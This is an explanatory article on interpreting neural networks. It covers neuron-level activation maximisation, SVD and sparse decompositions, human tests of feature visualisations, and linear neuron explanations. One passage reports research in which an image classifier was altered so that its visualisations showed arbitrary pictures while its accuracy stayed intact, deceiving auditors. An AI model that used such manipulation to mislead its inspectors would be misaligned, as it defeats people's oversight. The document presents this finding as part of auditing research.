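# Interpreting neural networks by single neurons and by layer-wide decompositions

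## Neurons, layers and singular vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights control these steps, and a training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The resulting program works, but nobody can read it the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability research tries to find out what its parts do.

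Researchers first tried to interpret deep networks through their individual units, called neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). This approach looks for the input that a given neuron responds to most. A different approach describes a whole layer at once by directions that combine many neurons, usually found with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix. The two approaches start from the same weights but can give different results even for a layer with two neurons.

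### A layer and its neurons

A layer takes a list of numbers, the vector x, and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b contains a fixed shift for each neuron, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The best-known choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix and shift. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, which multiplies the inputs by the weights in that row, adds up the products and its shift, and applies σ to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form the vector that the next layer takes as input.

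Take a layer with two inputs, two neurons and no shift, where W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Neuron A computes 2x₁ + x₂ and neuron B computes x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (1, 1), both neurons output 3.

Activation maximisation finds the input of a fixed length that makes a neuron's activation largest. Dumitru Erhan proposed it in 2009, and Feucht and Bau (2024) describe it in *Neuron Interpretation*. The length must be fixed because doubling the input to neuron A, for example, doubles its response. For a neuron that receives the input directly, the best input is its own row of weights, scaled to the fixed length. Neuron A's best input of length 1 is (2, 1)/√5, which gives a response of √5, or about 2.24. No such formula exists for a neuron deep inside a network, so researchers start from a random image and change it step by step to raise the activation. Feucht and Bau report that, in a network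 trained on handwritten digits, this search produced lines and curves in particular positions for early neurons and entire digits for late ones.

A neuron can also respond strongly to inputs other than its best one. Neurons A and B both respond to (1, 1)/√2 with 2.12, which is 95 percent of their maximum. Neuron A's best input drives neuron B to 80 percent of its maximum, although someone who labelled the two neurons by their best inputs would conclude that they detect different things.

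The word "neuron" means slightly different things in different architectures. In a convolutional network, long the standard image classifier, a small filter slides across the image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it, but in most of the work that Feucht and Bau survey, the whole channel counts as one neuron.

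Language models use the transformer architecture, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every block reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform each token's vector separately, and their hidden units are the transformer's neurons. Each neuron has weights for writing to the residual stream as well as for reading from it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream.

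In many recent models, neurons read their input in a more complicated way. In the SwiGLU design that Tigges and colleagues study, each neuron has two rows of weights, which give two weighted sums. One of them, the gate, passes through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the neuron's activation is the product of the result and the other sum. This product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron writes the opposite of its vector, so a full account of the neuron has to cover both strongly positive and strongly negative activations.

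### The singular value decomposition

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. A basis is a set of directions that can serve as coordinates for the layer's activations. The neurons are one of infinitely many bases.

The SVD picks out one of them by applying activation maximisation to the whole layer. It first finds the input of length 1 that makes the output vector Wx longest. In the example, this input is (1, 1)/√2, which gives the output (2.12, 2.12), of length 3. Neuron A's best input gives an output of length only 2.86, so the input that the layer amplifies most is not the best input of either neuron. The SVD then searches the inputs at right angles to the first. In two dimensions that leaves only (1, −1)/√2, which the layer amplifies by a factor of 1.

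With more dimensions the procedure goes on until no directions are left, and it ends with the formula

W = U S Vᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term of the sum takes the component of the input along the direction v, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along the direction u. The factors s are the singular values, in decreasing order, and the u's and v's are the singular vectors. The v's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. In the example, each v equals its u because W is symmetric. In general, u and v differ and may have different dimensions.

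The input (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), its component along the sum direction (1, 1)/√2, and (1, −1), its component along the difference direction (1, −1)/√2. The first term triples (2, 2) to (6, 6), and the second leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Adding the results gives (7, 5), the same output that the two neurons compute from their rows.

The blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares these terms with the neurons of an MLP block, which also read along one direction and write along another. Unlike SVD terms, neurons apply a nonlinear function between reading and writing. An MLP block also commonly has about four times as many neurons as its input has dimensions, so the neurons' directions cannot all be orthogonal to one another, the way singular directions are.

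Singular values also rank the terms. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest approximation to W possible with k terms, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the example, the first term is a matrix with 1.5 in every position, and it accounts for 90% of the sum of W's squared entries. The two neurons are identical in this one-term approximation.

The decomposition does not fix the signs of the singular vectors. Reversing both u and v in a term leaves their product unchanged, so (−1, −1)/√2 is as good a first singular vector as (1, 1)/√2. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, showed how this misleads people in practice. They took 265 photographs of ten faces, drew 200 of them at random and computed the singular vectors, which can be displayed as face images. When they repeated the draw, the second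 image, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative. Their remedy is to choose the sign that agrees with most of the data. When two singular values are equal, there is even more choice, because any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors will do.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary for a matrix alone, but it affects the output of a layer with ReLU. The matrix maps the input (1, 1)/√2 to (2.12, 2.12) and the reversed input to (−2.12, −2.12), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Anyone interpreting a singular vector therefore has to look at both the vector and its negative.

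### What the nonlinear function does to each basis

For the input (1, −1), the weighted sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, so the vector before ReLU is (1, −1), which lies entirely along the difference direction. ReLU changes this vector to (1, 0), which has a component of 0.71 along each of the two singular directions. The output therefore has a component along the sum direction, although the input had none.

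ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so neuron A's activation depends only on A's sum before ReLU, and the same holds for B. However, ReLU mixes the singular directions. The SVD of W describes the matrix exactly, but it leaves out the ReLU that the layer applies afterward.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) determined which linear changes of coordinates before an activation function σ can be replaced by a linear change after it. These are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If σ is the identity, every invertible A qualifies. For ReLU, the only ones that qualify reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. The 45-degree rotation between the neurons and the singular directions in the example therefore does not qualify.

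They also tested this on a small image classifier. They applied either a random reordering with rescaling or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The reordered networks lost significantly less accuracy than the rotated ones, as expected from the algebra.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates that an architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The hidden units of an MLP block have one. The residual stream has none by design. One could apply any invertible matrix to every vector in it and undo the change in the weights that read from it, and the network would behave identically despite having different coordinates. Interpreting the 300th number in the residual stream is therefore unlikely to be fruitful, and a method that finds its own directions,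 such as the SVD, has more to offer. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will, though Godfrey and colleagues cite a finding by Bau and others that neurons in image classifiers are more interpretable than random combinations of them.

The singular vectors of a ReLU layer's weights depend partly on a choice of scale that makes no difference to what the network computes. If we multiply neuron A's weights by ten and divide the next layer's weights on its output by ten, the network computes the same function as before, and neuron A's best input is still (2, 1)/√5. But the matrix now has the rows (20, 10) and (1, 2), and its first singular vector has moved from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.89, 0.45), which is almost the same as neuron A's best input.

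### Weights and recorded activations

Computing the SVD of W requires only the weights. Researchers can instead run the network on many inputs, record a layer's activations as the rows of a matrix, subtract each neuron's average, and decompose the result. The singular vectors with one entry per neuron are then the principal components, the directions along which the recorded activations vary most, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variance along each. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so their average is usually far from zero, and without the subtraction the first singular vector may simply point towards that average.

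The SVD of the weights shows how strongly a layer would amplify each direction if an input contained it, while principal components show which directions varied most on the inputs chosen for recording. In the example, if the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the weighted sums before ReLU have variance 9 along the sum direction and 1 along the difference direction, and the principal components coincide with the singular vectors of W. If the inputs instead have a standard deviation of 1 along the sum direction and 10 along the difference direction, the weighted sums have standard deviations of 3 and 10. The first principal component is then the difference direction, which the weights amplify least.

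Principal components depend on the dataset, so they can change even when the network stays the same. The singular vectors of the weights do not change with the dataset, but some of them may describe directions that real inputs rarely contain.

### Features, superposition and overlapping directions

Interpreting a layer also requires knowing what its vectors represent. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in German. This definition is loose, but Elhage and colleagues found it hard to improve. They considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which includes too much, and counting only properties that people can understand, which excludes others the network may have learned. They tentatively defined features as properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have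 a dedicated neuron.

Neurons in smaller networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, from an image classifier, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three at 120 degrees. When one of the three features is present with strength 1, the other two each read −0.5, and ReLU can remove that error. When two are present at once, each reads 0.5 where it should read 1. So the scheme works well if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The gain is much larger in a space with many dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially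 with the number of dimensions.

If a layer does store features this way, it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, and too few singular vectors as well.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks do this to any great extent. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous early cases. Cammarata attributed the apparently arbitrary mixtures mostly to the way neurons generalise from one related thing to another, and argued that flaws in the architecture and weak tools made them look worse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write to a language model's output as well as at what makes them fire. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author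 of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different moments.

The belief in superposition led many researchers to layer-wide methods whose directions need not be at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the layer has neurons, so in principle each feature can have its own. The main claimed advantage of SAEs over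 neurons was sparseness, but in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute even this advantage for MLP neurons.

Non-negative factorisation makes a different change. It approximates the matrix of recorded activations as a product of two matrices with no negative entries, so components can add but never cancel. The SVD relies on cancelling. It writes the activation (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5) plus (0.5, −0.5), where the −0.5 cancels the 0.5 on neuron B. After ReLU no activation is negative, and a description in terms of parts that are present or absent is often easier to understand. Both methods need data, and both can give different results when a researcher changes the number of components or the random starting point.

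### Three questions for every method

We can judge a method by whether people can interpret its units, whether the units account for what the layer does, and whether changing a unit changes the output as the interpretation predicts. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

A good way to test a description of a neuron is to use it to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a second model as judge. The judge could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, and a harder test was to predict the strength of the neuron's response at each token. In the range of strong activations, substituting the predicted values for a removed neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that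 any such substitution could repair. The role of weak activations is much less clear.

A short list of striking units can mislead because it may leave out much of what a layer does. The first singular term of the two-neuron layer holds nine tenths of the squared weights, yet it maps the input (1, −1) to (0, 0), while the real layer gives (1, 0). In a language model, one can measure how much a set of units covers by removing the others and recording how much worse the predictions become. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in one model and found that its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. Even a small share of a large layer can be more neurons than anyone can read. Within the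 Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold.

Answering the third question requires intervention, because a unit may respond reliably to something that the rest of the network does not use. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing a neuron or a direction, for example by fixing it at zero or at its average value, and observing how the output changes. In the example, the input (1, −1) gives (1, 0) after ReLU. Setting neuron A to zero at that point changes this to (0, 0) and leaves neuron B unaffected. Removing the difference direction instead changes it to (0.5, 0.5). Neuron B, which was inactive, is now active, and the next layer receives exactly what it would have received from a weak input along the sum direction, (1/6, 1/6). Any change in the output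 then combines the effects of losing the difference signal and falsely activating neuron B.

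## Pictures of what single neurons prefer in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a convolutional image classifier from the mid-2010s. It has 6.8 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and it learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about a million labelled examples in ImageNet. It is still the best-known case of activation maximisation because *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented a synthetic image for every one of its channels. Much of the later testing of the method used the same network.

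### From noise to a picture

For a neuron deep inside a network, activation maximisation means searching for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Starting from random noise, a program changes only the image and leaves the network's weights fixed. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much a small change would raise the score, and it moves all the pixels a little way in that direction:

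x ← x + η∇(a(x) − λR(x))

with η as the step size. Erhan's original version had almost no penalty.

Without one, the search usually ends in an image that makes the neuron fire strongly but looks like static. Olah and colleagues connect these images with adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They do not fully understand what causes the static, but part of the cause is layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. These layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every step adds a little of it to the image.

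One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning sharp changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. R(x) can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program can blur the image slightly after every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, which contain high frequencies too. Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters then stops working, while a dog's ear is still recognisable after a rotation of a few degrees.

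The search can also use a Fourier parameterisation, which describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The program then adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that a step of a given size changes broad shapes more than fine detail, and they treated colours in a similar way. Changing coordinates like this leaves the maxima where they were but changes the search's path, and therefore which of many local maxima it reaches. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different pictures.

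Learned priors produce the most photorealistic images. For example, the search can be limited to images that a second network can produce, where that network is trained to generate realistic images. But nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine the Fourier coordinates with random transformations. Each picture took 2,560 steps. At every step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

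### Positions, channels, classes and layers

A channel has an activation at every position in the image, so a researcher has to choose how to define a(x). Maximising the channel at one position gives a single instance of the pattern. Maximising it over all positions, as Olah and colleagues mostly did, rewards an image that repeats the pattern everywhere.

Each neuron in the last layer stands for a category such as "feather". To picture what it prefers, one can optimize an image to raise either the category's raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw scores. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of the other categories, which does little to make the image look like a feather.

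DeepDream maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer, which is the squared length of the layer's activation vector. For a single matrix and inputs of fixed length, the best input would be the first singular vector, so DeepDream is a nonlinear analogue of the first step of the SVD. The method also works for combinations of neurons, since a(x) can be any weighted sum of their activations. Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. Other researchers have made pictures of singular vectors in the same way.

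### Edges, textures, objects, and cats with cars

The pictures for InceptionV1 show edges in the first layers, then textures and patterns, then parts of objects, such as eyes or dog heads, and finally whole objects. This order fits the usual account of image classifiers, in which each layer builds its features out of simpler ones in the layer before.

A single picture can suggest too narrow a description of what a neuron prefers. For neuron 143 in the layer mixed4a, the search produced what looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards pictures for differing from one another. For each picture, they multiplied the activation maps of every pair of channels position by position and added up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which channels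 fire together but not where, so it captures something like the style of an image. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of each pair of pictures, summed over all pairs.

With this term, the pictures for neuron 143 all showed fur, but some had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way. Photographs that activate the neuron broadly confirmed that it responds to fur, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. A neuron in mixed5a turned out to respond to several kinds of ball. However, because the term pushes the pictures to differ, it can also add unrelated details, often eyes.

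The diverse pictures for neuron 55 in mixed4e, the polysemantic neuron that responds to cats and cars, also show foxes. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, although researchers still dispute why neurons respond to such mixtures.

### The rest of the response range

Even a diverse set of pictures shows only what activates a neuron strongly. How much this leaves out depends on how much the neuron's weaker activations affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a later image classifier. They set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5 percent of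 its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent.

Each of those 100 images matters more than seven times as much as an average one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total effect. Some of the effect on the remaining images may come from removing the neuron's average activation, a constant that carries no information about the picture. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average instead of zero would have separated this part of the effect from the rest.

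The images that activate a neuron moderately can be quite different from those that activate it most. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, while at lower activations the typical images show dogs and similar animals. A diversity term would not necessarily reveal the dogs, because it only makes the pictures differ from one another, and they must all still activate the neuron very strongly.

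*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proved that the extremes of a function generally determine little about its other values. Neurons A (2x₁ + x₂) and B (x₁ + 2x₂) from the two-neuron layer are an example. Their best inputs differ if the input's length is fixed, but pixels have a limited brightness and no fixed total length. If each input can range from 0 to 1, both neurons reach their maximum of 3 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their pictures are identical. Yet for the input (1, 0), neuron A gives 2, nearer its maximum, and neuron B gives 1, nearer its minimum.

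By the theorem, this can happen with any neural network. Suppose a rule predicts a neuron's activation on new images from only its most and least activating images and their activations. For every network, there is another with the same two images and activations where the rule's prediction for some image is off by at least half of the neuron's range. In the worst case, then, the rule does no better than always guessing the middle of the range. The result also holds for much more restricted functions, such as convex ones, and for linear functions with more than one input.

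This result rules out a proof that the pictures are reliable for an unknown network. But training may never produce the network with the misleading extremes, and people who look at the pictures know a good deal about photographs. Experiments are needed to show how well the pictures work in practice.

### How the network processes the pictures

The penalties and random transformations improve the pictures but also influence what appears in them. Researchers developed most of these choices on InceptionV1 and judged them largely by how good the results looked. No setting is neutral, because the result is noise without a regulariser, while a very strong one makes the method similar to searching through real photographs, and the accidental correlations that synthetic images were meant to avoid return.

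Geirhos and colleagues showed that the pictures can also be completely wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that its last-layer neurons produced arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. This works because synthetic images are easy to tell from photographs at every stage of the search, so a network can contain parts that affect only synthetic images. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 neurons of a layer produce nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy. An auditor therefore cannot rely on such pictures when the network comes from someone else.

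Few networks are built to deceive an auditor, so the more important question is whether ordinary networks also process synthetic pictures and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1. They used synthetic pictures of what last-layer neurons prefer, because each of these neurons stands for a known category, and compared the activations these pictures cause in earlier layers with those that photographs cause. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 the similarity between photographs of different categories. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Before that rise, a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be.

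They concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The measurement supports a narrower claim, because it covers only one way of making pictures and only the neurons of the last layer, and a picture of a category could reasonably differ from photographs in its colours and textures. But the mismatch extends to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should have activated the network much as a photograph of a cat does. They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and looking at real photographs as well, although other researchers have shown how to manipulate those too.

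### Testing the pictures on people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict how a neuron in InceptionV1 will respond. Each participant saw nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Alongside these were two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and the participant had to choose the strongly activating one. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The reference images were synthetic in one condition, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and photographs from ImageNet in another.

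The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 ± 4 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 percent with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they were right, almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, specialists did no better than laypeople, and accuracy was again higher with photographs (91 percent) than with synthetic images (72 percent). Neurons the experimenters had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

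Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues respond that this is the right test because people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That seems fair, but it doesn't address another advantage claimed for synthetic images. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs cannot easily show which of the two a neuron responds to, whereas the search that produces a synthetic image should add a face only if the face raises the activation.

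Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test of whether the synthetic images isolate what causes a neuron to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a square. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the neuron more. If the synthetic images do isolate the cause, they should help people see which square hides it.

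The 323 online participants each saw one type of reference image or none. Those who saw synthetic images were right 68 percent of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were right 66 or 67 percent of the time. Participants without reference images were still right 60 percent of the time, and one can often guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for synthetic images, but it does not support the idea that they are much better than photographs at showing what causes a neuron to activate.

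The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. In the experiment with whole photographs, synthetic images scored about 30 points on this measure and photographs about 40. In the experiment with covered photographs, every kind of reference scored 6 to 8. The pictures helped people recognise the kind of image a neuron responds to far more than they helped them find the part of the image that matters.

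Both experiments used the same small network. Larger networks might have clearer neurons, perhaps because they have room to give each feature its own neuron. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with whole photographs on nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen neurons.

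With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent for all nine models, and no model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Scores were slightly lower for two of the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every model for which the researchers made both. They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to do it. A version of ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples gave better synthetic images than the ordinary version, which fits the idea that noise-like solutions are part of why synthetic images help less, but photographs were still far more helpful.

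The task behind these scores was easy because the two test photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues made it a little harder for two of the models by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead. Accuracy dropped sharply when people were given example photographs, and almost to chance when they were given synthetic images. The distributions of activations were smooth with a single peak, so nothing suggested that the harder images belonged to a separate mode of the neuron's behaviour. People had learned what a neuron's extreme images look like, but this helped them little with images only slightly less extreme.

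None of the nine models is large by current standards, so the experiment does not show what happens in much larger ones. Extending it would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 neurons in InceptionV1 alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) describes an automated version of the test that replaces human choices with a measure of image similarity. Its scores correlate closely with those of the human participants.

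### Pictures that match real activations

One response to these results has been to make better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that roughly matches the distribution of activations that reference photographs cause in several layers, instead of maximising the activation. The references are photographs of a category or, for a neuron inside the network, patches of photographs that activate it strongly.

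The program compares two distributions by sorting a channel's activations for the synthetic image and for the references, then matching them by rank. It adjusts the image to reduce the squared differences between matched activations. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere would have too many high activations in some channel, so the search avoids the repetition that the usual objective rewards. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's response. Without this weighting, a picture for a neuron that detects beaks could contain grass, because birds often stand on it.

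VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues tested pictures of ResNet-50's categories using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP matched the right category to 67 percent of VITAL's pictures, 7 percent of those made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, and 69 percent of real photographs. In a separate test, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of the competing methods, both for fitting the name of a category and for resembling the photographs that activate a neuron. The descriptions they wrote of VITAL's pictures in their own words were also closer to the true category.

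VITAL addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured by making the synthetic image activate earlier layers as photographs do. But recognising a picture is easier than predicting how a neuron will respond. The study compared VITAL's pictures with other synthetic images, so it does not show whether people learn more from them than from the photographs used to make them. Those photographs are the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, so VITAL's pictures for neuron 136 would still leave out the dogs that activate it less strongly.

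### Neurons as weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng tried to cover the whole range by giving up pictures for words with numbers attached. A linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation on the image x as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that the concept c is present in the image and each w is a weight. The probabilities come either from ImageNet's labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A program first fits weights for thousands of concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a short explanation from the best candidates, adding one concept at a time until another would improve the prediction too little, with ten as the limit. The fit uses all activations and not only the highest. The explanation of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and the method also picks up the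 dogs, which earlier methods missed.

On new images, linear explanations' predictions for neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method tested. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. They scored the result so that 1 means no change in the network's loss and 0 means no improvement over using the neuron's average activation. Linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times as high as the earlier methods, which scored at most about 0.02, but they still recovered very little of what a neuron contributes.

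Low scores like these had been easy to overlook because the usual test is lenient. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes it, people see the images that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them. Under this test, "animal" is a perfect description of a neuron that responds only to dogs, because the top images all show animals and the test leaves out the cats and horses that don't activate the neuron.

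*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 validation images. Having online raters check every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, and the answers would be unreliable because raters were wrong about 23 percent of the time. An ImageNet category has 50 images in the validation set, so one rater with that error rate would wrongly mark more than 11,000 other images as belonging to it.

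They reduced the cost by mostly showing raters the images with the greatest influence on the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and SigLIP's prediction about the concept. To remove the bias this introduced, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of being sampled. To deal with rating errors, they collected three ratings per image and combined them with SigLIP's prediction using Bayes' rule. Together these steps made the study about 40 times cheaper.

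The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, using 180 images per description. Linear explanations scored highest, even when limited to one concept. SigLIP was used in both the winning method and the scoring, which might have favoured that method. But linear explanations also won in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), when the scores combined the ratings without SigLIP's prediction. Two methods in which language models write the descriptions did no better than simpler ones, partly because they described the top images in too much detail. The language models dated from 2024, and current ones might do better.

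The best average correlation was about 0.2, so a description accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Either the descriptions are poor, or many of these neurons do not correspond to anything a single phrase can describe.

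## Neurons compared with random directions in AlexNet

Studying neurons one at a time makes most sense if a neuron is a better unit of analysis than the other directions in its layer. Two studies compared neurons with random directions in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and reached opposite conclusions. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the last of which (conv5) has 256 neurons. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each neuron takes the whole output of the previous layer as input.

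### Top images for random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the held-out images that most activate a neuron, then did the same for random directions. If φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations for the image x, the top images for a random direction v are those with the largest φ(x)·v.

They first tried this on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The images that most activated one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke, while those for one random direction were nearly all 5s. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, and again the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and that the neurons are no better than a random basis for inspecting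 it.

The evidence was a few rows of images with captions that the researchers wrote themselves. They did not count how often a row was coherent or have people judge the rows without knowing which came from neurons.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured interpretability with a score instead of judging it by eye. They merged several data sets into one called Broden, whose images are labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

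For each neuron, a program records the activation maps for all the images and finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. If M is the marked region and L the region labelled with a concept, the score is

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over the data set before dividing.

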